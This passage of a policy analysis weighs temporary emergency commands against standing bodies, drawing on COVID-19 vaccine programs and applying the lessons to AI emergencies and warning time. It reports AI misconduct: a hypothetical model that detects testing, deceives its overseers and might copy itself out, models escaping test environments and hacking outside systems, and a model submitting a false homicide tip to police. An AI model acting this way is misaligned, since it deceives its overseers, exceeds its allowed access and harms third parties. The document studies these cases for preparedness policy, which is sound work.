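The argument works best for an emergency that lasts for months and requires something new, such as a vaccine. The command then has time to learn, and its temporary money and senior staff can make a large difference. The command also needs permanent agencies that can lend it skilled people and understand the industry involved. COVID-19 vaccines met all these conditions, but the market for protective equipment did not meet the last one.

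Some AI emergencies could also meet these conditions. If AI systems found a weakness in software that thousands of organisations use, and attackers were not yet exploiting it, a temporary command could spend months coordinating repairs. That command would be hard to design in advance because its work would depend on which software was affected and who maintained it.

The argument is much weaker if the main harm could occur within days. A government might name a leader in an afternoon and start work within a week, as FEMA did with Airbridge, but it could not train specialists or negotiate access to the data of an unfamiliar AI company in that time. In such an emergency, the fourth premise fails unless the specialists and agreements are already in place, in which case the government is no longer building its response from nothing.

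## The argument for a standing body

If specialists and agreements are to be in place before a fast emergency, someone has to employ the specialists and keep the agreements current in the years when nothing happens. The case for giving that job to a standing body has four premises:

1. Delay at the start of an emergency is costly.
2. Skills fade when a team disperses.
3. A government cannot improvise contracts, data links and exercises once an emergency has begun.
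4. A standing body will still be ready when the government calls on it.

The fourth premise is the weakest, but the argument fails without it, because a standing body that has lost its staff and fallen out of practice saves no time.

### The cost of a late start

Delay does the most damage when harm grows exponentially. If infections double every four days, starting the response twelve days late leaves eight times as many cases to handle. When harm accumulates at a steady rate, the same delay adds only twelve days' worth.

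In the 2009 influenza pandemic, American manufacturers successfully made and tested a vaccine, but it was not widely available until the virus had spread through the population. HHS concluded in 2010 that the country needed faster ways to develop and produce vaccines, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). An earlier start by officials would have solved only part of this problem. Rick Bright, a former director of BARDA, said in KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* that growing an influenza vaccine in eggs or cells can take ten months after scientists know the genetic sequence.

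Delay also matters when governments compete for scarce supplies. The United States agreed to buy Moderna's vaccine in August 2020 and was distributing it in December. Britain agreed to buy it in November and authorised it on 8 January 2021, but did not start using it until April. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) acknowledges that countries with early deals generally received the first doses. The example supports starting early, but it does not show that a permanent body would have started earlier, because both governments bought their vaccines through temporary bodies.

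### How quickly skills fade

*Organisational forgetting* is the term economists and management researchers use for the know-how an organisation loses when it stops or slows its work. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple measured it in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), a study of the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. The yards needed less labour for each ship as they gained experience, but recent production helped far more than older production, which indicates that know-how faded. The researchers estimated that, without new production, a yard kept only about 75 percent of its know-how from one month to the next. At that rate, about 3 percent would remain after a year.

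Peter Thompson later re-examined the same yards with fuller data and estimated that knowledge was lost much more slowly, so the 3 percent figure is probably too pessimistic even for shipbuilding. It is also unclear how well either estimate applies to an emergency command, where a few senior people hold much of the knowledge and might still be reachable a year later. Even so, the general finding that knowledge fades is a reason for any government to be cautious about planning to reassemble an old team.

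BARDA officials take a similar view of vaccine factories. They told GAO that a factory needs regular work to refine its processes and maintain the expertise to produce quickly on a large scale. Experience making small batches for clinical trials does not necessarily carry over to production for a whole country.

### What Britain improvised in 2020

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce is a good test of the third premise because it began with little. By the end of March 2020, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had identified an urgent need for dedicated work on vaccines and treatments, and he proposed the taskforce in response. Kate Bingham, its first chair, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the original team was a small group of civil servants in the business department with little expertise in the pharmaceutical industry and no close relationships with vaccine companies.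 Alexandra Jones, who led that team, confirmed to the inquiry on 20 January 2025 that before the pandemic the country had limited capacity to manufacture vaccines and none for mRNA vaccines.

The Taskforce nonetheless bought vaccines quickly. It recruited people from industry, universities and the rest of the civil service, and they examined about 200 vaccines in development. They first ruled out any that could not enter clinical trials in 2020, then chose seven that used several technologies. A panel of four ministers approved the deals, and the Treasury agreed to a budget of £5.2 billion in July. By mid-November the Taskforce had outline agreements for all seven vaccines. On 8 December Britain became the first country to give an authorised Pfizer dose outside a trial.

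In its business case, the Taskforce estimated that each vaccine had a 5 to 10 percent chance of success. If the seven chances were independent, the probability that at least one vaccine would work was between 30 and 52 percent. The true probability could have been lower, since several vaccines might have failed for the same reason. By September 2022 the British regulator had authorised six of the seven and was still considering the other. The Taskforce deserves credit for backing several vaccines, but by its own estimates it was also very lucky.

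A government can therefore improvise contracts within a few months if it has money and the companies are eager to sell. Factories were harder to improvise, and although the Taskforce invested more than £405 million in manufacturing, the investments that helped most in the first year used existing sites. Oxford Biomedica installed new bioreactors in its vaccine plant and made the active substance for over 76 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. A Wockhardt plant in North Wales filled vials for over 87 million doses. The government had also supported Oxford's vaccine technology since 2016.

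Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the inquiry, gives similar weight to earlier preparation in *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, crediting decades of research and existing networks of experts as well as the Taskforce. In a written statement to Parliament, Keir Starmer (2026), then prime minister, named the life sciences industry and the public health system among the reasons for the country's success. Both are permanent institutions, although neither is an emergency command.

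Operation Warp Speed needed months to set up its data system and rehearse distribution. The third premise is therefore too strong for an emergency that allows months of preparation, but very plausible for one that lasts days.

Some links are also cheap enough to maintain that a government has little reason to let them lapse and rebuild them in the next emergency. Britain set up a registry of people willing to join vaccine trials, and about 350,000 had signed up by the time the Taskforce wrote its recommendations. Of these, 94 percent were willing to hear about research on other diseases. The Taskforce wanted the health service to stay in regular contact with them so that researchers could recruit quickly in the next pandemic.

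### Whether voters reward preparation

A standing body stays ready only if politicians keep funding it in years when it has little to show. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tests whether American voters give presidents any reason to do so. It combines county records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and separates *relief*, mostly payments after a disaster, from *preparedness*, such as flood control and emergency training.

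Healy and Malhotra tested whether the president's party did better in a county after more spending there in the three years before an election. Their method controls for lasting differences between counties, national swings in each election, the damage each county had suffered and how it had voted last time.

Voters rewarded relief but not preparedness. Doubling relief payments raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point on average. Healy and Malhotra repeated the analysis five times, leaving out one election each time. The estimated effect of preparedness on the vote ranged from slightly negative to almost zero, and none of the five estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

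The preparedness spending seems to have worked, though. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles was associated with about 0.13 percent less damage in the next cycle, or 0.11 percent after adjusting for earlier relief and damage. Disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year and the government spent only $195 million a year preparing for them, so even a small percentage reduction in damage was large relative to the added spending. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The government nevertheless spent almost 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

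The $15 figure does not apply to a standing emergency command. It covers damage to property and crops from natural disasters, and much of the spending went on physical protection such as flood works. Healy and Malhotra made a separate estimate for spending meant to improve the emergency response, which is closer to what a standing body does, but it was too imprecise to support a conclusion. Counties also did not receive the money at random, so some other difference between them could explain part of the reduction in damage.

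The finding about voters is more relevant and has several plausible explanations. Relief often reaches people directly and soon after they need it, whereas the benefits of preparedness may come years later, under another president, and nobody can see the damage that did not happen. H-CORE lost its budget line, as one would expect from such incentives, although voters had probably never heard of it.

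Voters may be open to the case for a standing body. A later study in the journal *Political Behavior*, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), found that people oppose preparedness spending mainly because they lack information about its advantages over relief or misunderstand them, not because they lack personal experience with disasters. This suggests that living through a pandemic will not by itself make people want to pay to prepare for the next one.

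Governments can also end preparations they disagree with. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled $766 million in contracts for mRNA vaccines against influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. The agreement with Moderna had allowed the government to buy doses before a pandemic began. HHS told KFF Health News that further investment in Moderna's bird flu vaccine was "not scientifically or ethically justifiable". "You can't just turn this all back on," said Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, who doubted that HHS could test and license updated vaccines quickly after losing a quarter of its staff.

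A government may not notice that it is unprepared. In July 2024 the first report of Britain's COVID-19 inquiry concluded that the country had been "ill prepared", according to VaccineNation, a site that covers vaccine policy. Before the pandemic, many people had assumed that Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

### The reserve vaccine factories

The hardest case for supporters of standing bodies is the Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing (CIADM), a group of American vaccine factories that HHS set up in 2012 after the influenza pandemic. The program was a serious attempt to have manufacturing ready in advance, and it largely failed.

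HHS signed contracts with Emergent in Baltimore, Novartis in North Carolina and the Texas A&M University System. CSL Seqirus later took over the Novartis site. The contracts called for at least 50 million finished doses of influenza vaccine within four months of a pandemic. Between emergencies, the sites would train workers and help other companies develop and produce emergency drugs and vaccines. The government paid about $400 million for construction, equipment and training programs, and the operators added about $205 million, according to GAO.

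The sites received little regular work before the pandemic. BARDA placed six orders worth $33 million in total, mostly for small batches, and none went to the North Carolina site. In 2018 a joint team from BARDA and the Defense Department found that two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent. A similar Defense Department factory was using 38 percent, which the team also considered far too low.

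One reason was money. BARDA spent an average of about $4 million a year on orders, while officials estimated that keeping a single factory ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. BARDA sought money for this, but HHS left it out of its budgets for 2018 to 2020. BARDA then avoided certifying the sites as ready to help other companies, because doing so would have triggered fees it could not afford.

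Drug companies might have supplied the missing work, but they were reluctant to use the sites. Some worried that the government would push them out in an emergency. The sites also had no established record of making approved products of this kind, so a company risked delays by using them. This made it hard for the sites to attract the customers they needed to build a record.

Because they lacked work, the sites could not hire enough experienced workers or spend enough time testing their equipment. BARDA also found it hard to judge an idle factory's abilities, so its inspections were less thorough than they would have been during production.

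CSL Seqirus left the program in 2018. When COVID-19 arrived, HHS paid about $779 million to reserve capacity at the Baltimore and Texas sites. The Baltimore site stopped production from April to July 2021 after Emergent reported cross-contamination. FDA inspectors then found breaches of manufacturing rules that could have allowed one vaccine to contaminate another. BARDA and Emergent tried to correct the problems but later agreed to end the contract. Both sites had made some vaccine ingredients, but their officials could not tell GAO whether any had gone into doses that reached the public. HHS announced in 2022 that it was ending the whole program.

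GAO's audit does not prove that the idle years caused the contamination. Busy factories also have quality failures, and Emergent was expanding production rapidly. But inexperienced staff and lightly tested equipment make such failures more likely, and an internal HHS review attributed the sites' inability to produce quickly at scale to their lack of regular work.

Supporters of standing bodies can reply that the government never really funded one, because it paid for buildings but withheld the money for staff and practice. At the officials' estimates, the $779 million spent during the pandemic would have kept both remaining sites ready for between six and thirteen years. This is a fair explanation of what went wrong, but it does not support the fourth premise, which is a prediction about what governments will do. The American government left these factories underfunded for most of a decade,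 even though it had created them in response to a recent pandemic.

*VTF Recommendations* (2025), a confidential paper by Britain's Vaccine Taskforce that the inquiry later released, likewise says it is unrealistic to keep a sterile plant and its trained workforce on standby without constant demand. It recommends arrangements with working factories that could switch to filling vaccine vials in an emergency.

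HHS has moved in the same direction. It replaced the reserve factories with BioMaP, a partnership with a wider group of manufacturers under more flexible contracts. GAO warned in 2023 that such contracts need more expertise to manage and that the new program had no lasting source of money. In April 2022 HHS officials had said they had only half the contracting staff they needed. BARDA has kept its contractual links with manufacturers by maintaining the manufacturing consortium, but we can't tell from those links alone how well the companies would perform.

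Permanent organisations with regular work did much better in 2020. Britain's medicines regulator, for instance, assesses new drugs in ordinary years. It was the first in the world to approve the Pfizer vaccine, on 2 December 2020, and Hallett praises its innovative approach. Its staff had to work faster than usual, but they already knew how to assess a medicine. The fourth premise is most believable for a body whose everyday work uses the skills an emergency will require and gives the government a reason to keep funding it.

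### Britain and the European Union after the pandemic

Britain moved the Taskforce's work into permanent bodies more gradually than the United States did with the CAG. In August 2021 the Taskforce became a joint unit of the business and health departments. When it closed in September 2022, responsibility for vaccine supply passed to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which made it a permanent function. Work on domestic manufacturing went to the Office for Life Sciences, a unit shared by two departments. UKHSA (2025) told the inquiry that it now combines the expertise of the Taskforce and several other bodies. That is the agency's own assessment, and people recruited from industry for a crisis are among the most likely to leave when it ends.

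In a confidential paper, the Vaccine Taskforce proposed a single permanent successor, a National Vaccines Agency with an independent chair from industry. The agency would have overseen manufacturing, supply chains, stockpiles and clinical trial capacity, and warned companies about new diseases. The Taskforce admitted that the pace of its work would be "difficult to replicate in peacetime", and its case for a permanent body rested more on keeping networks of companies, researchers and officials together. The government instead divided the proposed agency's responsibilities.

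The European Union chose a permanent body. In 2021 the European Commission set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) as one of its own departments, with the job of preparing for health emergencies and making sure that Europe has the medicines and vaccines to deal with them. HERA did not exist when governments were competing for the first COVID-19 vaccines, so the figures that Britain uses to compare its record with the EU's concern a time before HERA. The UK government gives these dates for the deals, all of them in 2020:

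| Vaccine | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 17 May | 14 August | 20 May |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 20 July | 11 November | 22 July |
| Moderna | 30 November | 25 November | 11 August |

Britain's lead over the EU is clearest for Pfizer, at almost four months. For AstraZeneca, the lead depends on which document is counted, because Britain signed its supply agreement only on 28 August, two weeks after the date given for the EU. Elsewhere, the review dates Britain's Moderna deal to 16 November, which would put it before the EU's instead of after. The review is also a government's assessment of its own program, and the government has an interest in a favourable comparison.

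The table is therefore good evidence that temporary commands in Britain and the United States could buy quickly. It cannot show whether HERA would have been faster, and HERA has not yet faced an emergency on the scale of COVID-19. A fair test would be what HERA does in the first weeks of the next emergency of that scale.

The inquiry published its findings on vaccines on 16 April 2026 in Hallett (2026), *Module 4 Report*. In her accompanying statement, Hallett describes the development and distribution of vaccines as one of the success stories of the pandemic. She endorses the temporary model by asking that future plans include the rapid creation of specialist taskforces. But she also recommends a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness to develop, buy and manufacture vaccines and treatments. She writes that the capability Britain had in 2020 must not "wither".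 She therefore supports continuous preparation, but her five recommendations do not include a permanent operational agency like the one the Taskforce proposed.

### Capture, drift and the last crisis

A standing body may deal with the same few suppliers for years and start to serve their interests, a problem known as *capture*. Even without capture, it can become dependent on them. By 2020 HHS had two reserve sites left, and it paid more than $500 million for capacity at the one in Baltimore, whose abilities it had struggled to assess. The Taskforce's proposed agency would have managed the government's relationship with the vaccine industry, with a chair from that industry, and could have found it awkward to tell a valued company that its factory was not good enough.

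Temporary commands also have a version of this problem. They recruit industry executives with little time to examine their interests, and they may have to accept a supplier's claims because nobody on the staff can check them. Bingham's account of the first British team suggests how exposed such a group could be. Permanent staff have time to learn the industry and find alternative suppliers, which is an advantage if someone outside the body also audits its contracts.

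*Mission drift*, in which other aims gradually replace a body's original purpose, is harder to avoid. The Taskforce's paper promised that its recommendations would serve economic growth and "levelling up", the government's policy of reducing regional inequality, as well as preparedness. These aims could help keep a body funded between emergencies, but they could also lead it to favour a factory that provides jobs over one that would be more useful in a pandemic. Since a body needs regular work to stay ready, some drift is probably unavoidable. It does the least damage when the regular work exercises the same skills as the emergency work.

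Standing bodies also tend to prepare for the last crisis. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States shifted preparedness money towards terrorism. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. The reserve factories were a response to an influenza pandemic, and their contracts specified influenza vaccine, but a coronavirus caused the next pandemic.

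The usual reply is to build capabilities that work against many threats. Texas A&M built a plant that could make vaccines against several kinds of virus. The Taskforce recommended that Britain stay able to manufacture four types of vaccine, since nobody could know which would work best next time. This flexibility costs more than preparing for one disease, and the staff of a factory that can make many products still need to practise making some of them.

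This problem would be worse for a standing body for AI emergencies, because AI systems change so quickly that its knowledge could be out of date within months. But it could find regular work more easily than a reserve vaccine factory could. Throughout the year, its staff could test new models, investigate small incidents and rehearse with the companies, which would use many of the skills they would need in a serious emergency.

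## Warning time and assembly time in an AI emergency

A government needs a standing body for AI emergencies only if it could not build a temporary command in time. That depends on *warning time*, which runs from the first usable sign of a crisis to serious harm, and *assembly time*, which runs from the recognition of a crisis to a working command. If assembly takes 60 days and the warning lasts 90, a temporary command can be at work before serious harm begins. If the warning lasts two days, the country goes through the first 58 days of serious harm without one.

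### Operation Warp Speed's assembly time

Assembly time for Operation Warp Speed can be counted from either of two official declarations in 2020. HHS declared a public health emergency on 31 January (backdated to 27 January, as GAO notes), and President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days from 31 January | Days from 13 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | National emergency | 42 | 0 |
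| 16 March | Moderna's first trial begins | 45 | 3 |
| 15 May | Operation Warp Speed announced | 105 | 63 |
| 5 June | The two secretaries sign the memorandum | 126 | 84 |
| 11 December | First vaccine authorised | 315 | 273 |

The assembly time was therefore 105 days from the first declaration or 63 from the second. The lower figure is rather generous, because HHS had recognised an emergency six weeks before the president did. Both figures are also generous in ending at the announcement, since the departments took another three weeks to agree on how the command would work.

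By any of these counts, the command came too late to prevent serious harm. Tens of thousands of Americans had died of COVID-19 by 15 May. But the late start probably did less harm than the death toll suggests, because large efficacy trials began only in July, according to Hall and Packard, and the first vaccine was authorised 210 days after 15 May.

The harm caused by the delay depends on how much of the search for a remedy had to wait for the command. Suppose assembling the command takes A days and finding a remedy takes R days. If the search cannot begin until the command exists, help arrives after A + R days, so each day of assembly delays help by a day. If other people are already searching and the command only has to deliver what they find, help arrives after A or R days, whichever is longer. In that case, assembly doesn't delay help unless it takes longer than the search.

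The pandemic fell somewhere between these two cases. Much of the science began before the command existed, but the command was largely responsible for funding factories on a national scale. Setting it up earlier might have produced more doses in the first winter.

R could be much shorter in some AI emergencies. Suspending a user's account or disconnecting a server takes minutes once someone with the access and authority decides to do it, so there is no long search during which a command could be assembled.

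### Loss of control

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three scenarios: an AI system that escapes human control, foreign theft of a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the use of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates on loss of control and weapons, and notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. When considering timing, it makes sense to group theft with misuse and to treat AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure separately, because different people would notice them and be able to respond to them.

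In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to automate much of its AI research. The previous model had made this research two to three times as fast, and the new one makes it ten times as fast. The company's tests indicate that the model can recognise when it is being tested and can almost reliably deceive the scientists overseeing it. Its safety teams fear that it may soon break out of its secure research environment and copy itself to another data centre. The model generally seems helpful in ordinary use, but the evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying.

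The warning in this scenario could last weeks or months, but almost all of it is inside one company. Some employees are worried and do not know whom in the government to contact. Officials might have no warning of an event that the company's staff had feared since the first tests. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend regular interviews with employees at AI companies, a hotline with trained staff, and resident inspectors like those in the nuclear industry. These measures would give the government access to the company's warning but would not lengthen it.

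The company can also respond fastest. It can stop the model, cut its network connections or withdraw it from internal use. The government could order these steps, but it would need the company's engineers to carry them out. If the model had already copied itself to computers outside the company, the response would depend on their owners, who might be in another country.

Wasil and colleagues chose the scenario because it is plausible but do not estimate how likely it is. A much smaller incident in July 2026 suggests that a company can also be slow to use the warning it has. OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

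### Theft and misuse of a model

The theft of a model might come with no warning, because a thief tries to avoid notice. The company's security staff or an intelligence agency would probably be the first to discover it, perhaps only after the weights had been taken. By then the company would have lost its most useful power, the ability to switch the model off, because it cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's computers.

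Wasil and colleagues warn that a theft or leak of model weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. Neither a body that started work within an hour nor one that started two months later could get the weights back, although the faster one could use the extra time to warn likely victims and prepare defences. Most of the benefit would have to come from better security before the theft. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view of AI emergencies in general. They compare the measures they favour to fire-resistant building codes, and use fire escapes as the comparison for measures that only limit the damage.

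How quickly misuse can be stopped depends heavily on where the model runs. If people use it through the company's servers, the company can monitor their requests and suspend an account before an official would know there was a problem. It can also restrict dangerous abilities in advance. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

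If people download the weights and run the model on their own computers, the company cannot see what they ask and has no account to suspend. The first sign of a biological attack prepared this way might be patients arriving at a hospital. The government would then face an epidemic and perhaps a long search for a vaccine or drug, so a temporary command like Operation Warp Speed could again be suitable.

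### Attacks on infrastructure

Governments have already had a general warning of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. In June 2026, intelligence agencies said in a joint statement that the timeline was "not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, and mentioned hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

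A general warning does not include the date or target of an attack. Staff at a water plant might have only minutes between the first strange reading and a failed pump. They would probably be the first to see the attack, unless the attackers used a model on an AI company's servers and the company noticed. The plant's staff might not know that AI was involved.

Several groups would have to respond. Operators can disconnect equipment or run it by hand, software companies can repair the flaw, and AI companies can block the attackers' accounts. The government can investigate the attackers and pass information from one victim to the next. Sharing information is a good reason to have people ready on the first day, because a second hospital can protect itself with what the first has learned.

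The general warning, a few months before an attack, is still valuable if a government acts on it immediately. Operation Warp Speed took about that long to assemble, so a government that started when it received the warning could have a command, or at least trained staff, before the attack.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government time to plan for an AI-related threat before the public knew about it. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards,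 which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

The government acted on this information before the companies described their findings. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption and told them which older methods to find and remove (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

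The companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so it is impossible to say how much warning the government had. An earlier public sign came on 28 July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, but officials had four months before the NSA's advisory to consider what a later model might find.

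A temporary command might work well in this case because the remedy takes so long to apply. The end of June 2027 is 207 days after the joint statement, almost exactly as long as Operation Warp Speed took from its announcement to the first authorised vaccine. Hospitals, banks and local governments will probably need longer than two AI companies that knew about the weaknesses early. The new standards already exist, so most of the remaining work is getting thousands of organisations to adopt them in a sensible order. A command assembled in two or three months could still help with that.

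However, the switch to new encryption protects only future messages, not those that adversaries have already copied. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can.

The government was also fortunate in who made the discovery. Two American companies found the weaknesses and chose to report them, and they note in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Since the two companies made discoveries of this kind separately, a third group could too, and it might exploit the weaknesses without telling anyone. The companies also had somewhere to report because the NSA already employed people who understood cryptography, whereas a command created in response to the emergency would not yet have existed to receive the report.

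### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A company can report an incident only after noticing it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the killer.

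According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The police had a copy in the website's records, but it was labelled as spam and never reached investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

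The tip was far from an emergency. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and says the company briefed the White House on the ones involving government websites. The case is useful for its timing, since almost nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

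Stricter reporting deadlines would have saved little time. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law that requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the European code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if New York's deadline had applied to the Philadelphia tip, it would have saved only six of the 81 days, because a company cannot report an incident before finding it.

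Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious incident. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts had found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company noticed the missing set in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

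Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

In both cases, the evidence had been in Anthropic's records from the beginning. Without access to those records, even a standing body with excellent staff would have known nothing about either incident. Having someone check the companies' records regularly may therefore do more to lengthen the government's warning time than having a command ready.

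### A break-even calculation

When somebody does notice an emergency, a standing body is useful if it prevents enough harm to justify its cost in all the quiet years. As a rough test, it pays for itself if

p × r × L × d > C

where:

- p is the chance of an emergency in a given year;
- r is the chance that the body is ready when the emergency comes;
- L is the loss for each day without an effective response;
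- d is the number of days of loss that a ready body would save, compared with a command built during the emergency;
- C is the body's yearly cost.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose p is 5 percent, or one emergency every 20 years on average, L is $1 billion and d is 30 days. A body that was certain to be ready would be worth $1.5 billion a year. If r is 50 percent, the expected benefit is $750 million a year, well above a cost of $100 million. If r is 5 percent, the expected benefit is $75 million a year, which is less than the cost.

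With these numbers, the body breaks even when r is about 6.7 percent, or one chance in 15. After the reserve vaccine factories and H-CORE, a government should not assume the body will meet even this seemingly easy standard. A government also cannot choose r and C independently, because cutting the money for staff and exercises lowers C but may lower r by much more.

The value of d depends on the kind of emergency. Setting up a command sooner helps only if it ends the harm sooner. If a vaccine or a software migration takes seven months whatever the government does, d would be close to zero even if a standing body started 60 days earlier.

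A short emergency also limits d, because a standing body can save at most three days of losses in an attack that lasts three days. With the other numbers unchanged and r at 50 percent, the benefit would be $75 million, less than the cost. If the attack cost $10 billion a day, the benefit would be $750 million again. A standing body is therefore justified only if the emergency is both fast and very costly, or if early action prevents losses that would continue for weeks.

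### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every day's loss as equal, so it undervalues an early start when harm grows exponentially. It also leaves out the useful work staff do in ordinary years, such as finding a dangerous flaw in a model before its release. Both simplifications make a standing body look less valuable than it is.

Other omissions make the body look more valuable. The formula assumes that an unready body does no harm, but other agencies might wait for it to act before they start building their own command. Suppose they lose two days by waiting whenever the body is not ready. At r = 50 percent, the expected benefit falls only from $750 million to $700 million. At r = 5 percent, it falls from $75 million to minus $20 million, so the country would be worse off with the body even if it cost nothing.

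A standing body could also raise false alarms. With r at 50 percent, the example leaves a net benefit of $650 million a year after costs. One false alarm a year would cancel this if it did $650 million of damage, less than one day's loss in the imagined emergency. People employed to look for threats may find it safer to warn too often than to miss one, and after several false alarms companies might ignore the warnings.

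The weaknesses in cryptography were real, but the alarm also did harm in the week the public learned of them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. On the day the NSA called for an immediate acceleration, it also said, with two other federal offices, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, but they are hard to reconcile without knowing what the companies had found. Tsai records that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote "Do not underestimate it". British officials, however, saw no immediate threat. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. By Saturday a US official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

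A body that had rehearsed such an announcement might have handled it better. But some of the difficulty was unavoidable, because the government had to persuade organisations to act quickly without telling attackers where to look.

Misuse of power is the hardest harm to put into the formula. In an AI emergency, a body might need the power to inspect a company's records, stop a model or disconnect a network. Officials could use the same powers to punish a company that had criticised the administration, favour its competitors or read private conversations. A temporary command could abuse these powers too, but a permanent one has more years to do so and to get used to having them. The damage would depend on who held office and what the courts allowed, and no reasonable figure for L or C would include it.

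## Bodies and plans for AI emergencies at the end of 2026

In early December 2026 the United States had a temporary body for AI, the Super Intelligence Force, but it was not set up to command the response to an emergency. President Trump had announced it on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Several permanent agencies have some of the skills an AI emergency would require, though most have little power over AI companies. Britain, the European Union, China and Australia have each made different arrangements.

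The US government now prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI. Officials use it for systems that companies are testing today, so the task force's name does not mean it deals only with machines more capable than people.

### A task force with 120 days

The administration relies on cooperation with the companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening lines. According to Lawfare, one of the order's aims is to work with the private sector to modernise computer systems and protect them from outside threats.

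Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). On 29 September the president issued a second order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and signed a voluntary accord with six companies. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president praised the choice to work with the industry instead of regulating it.

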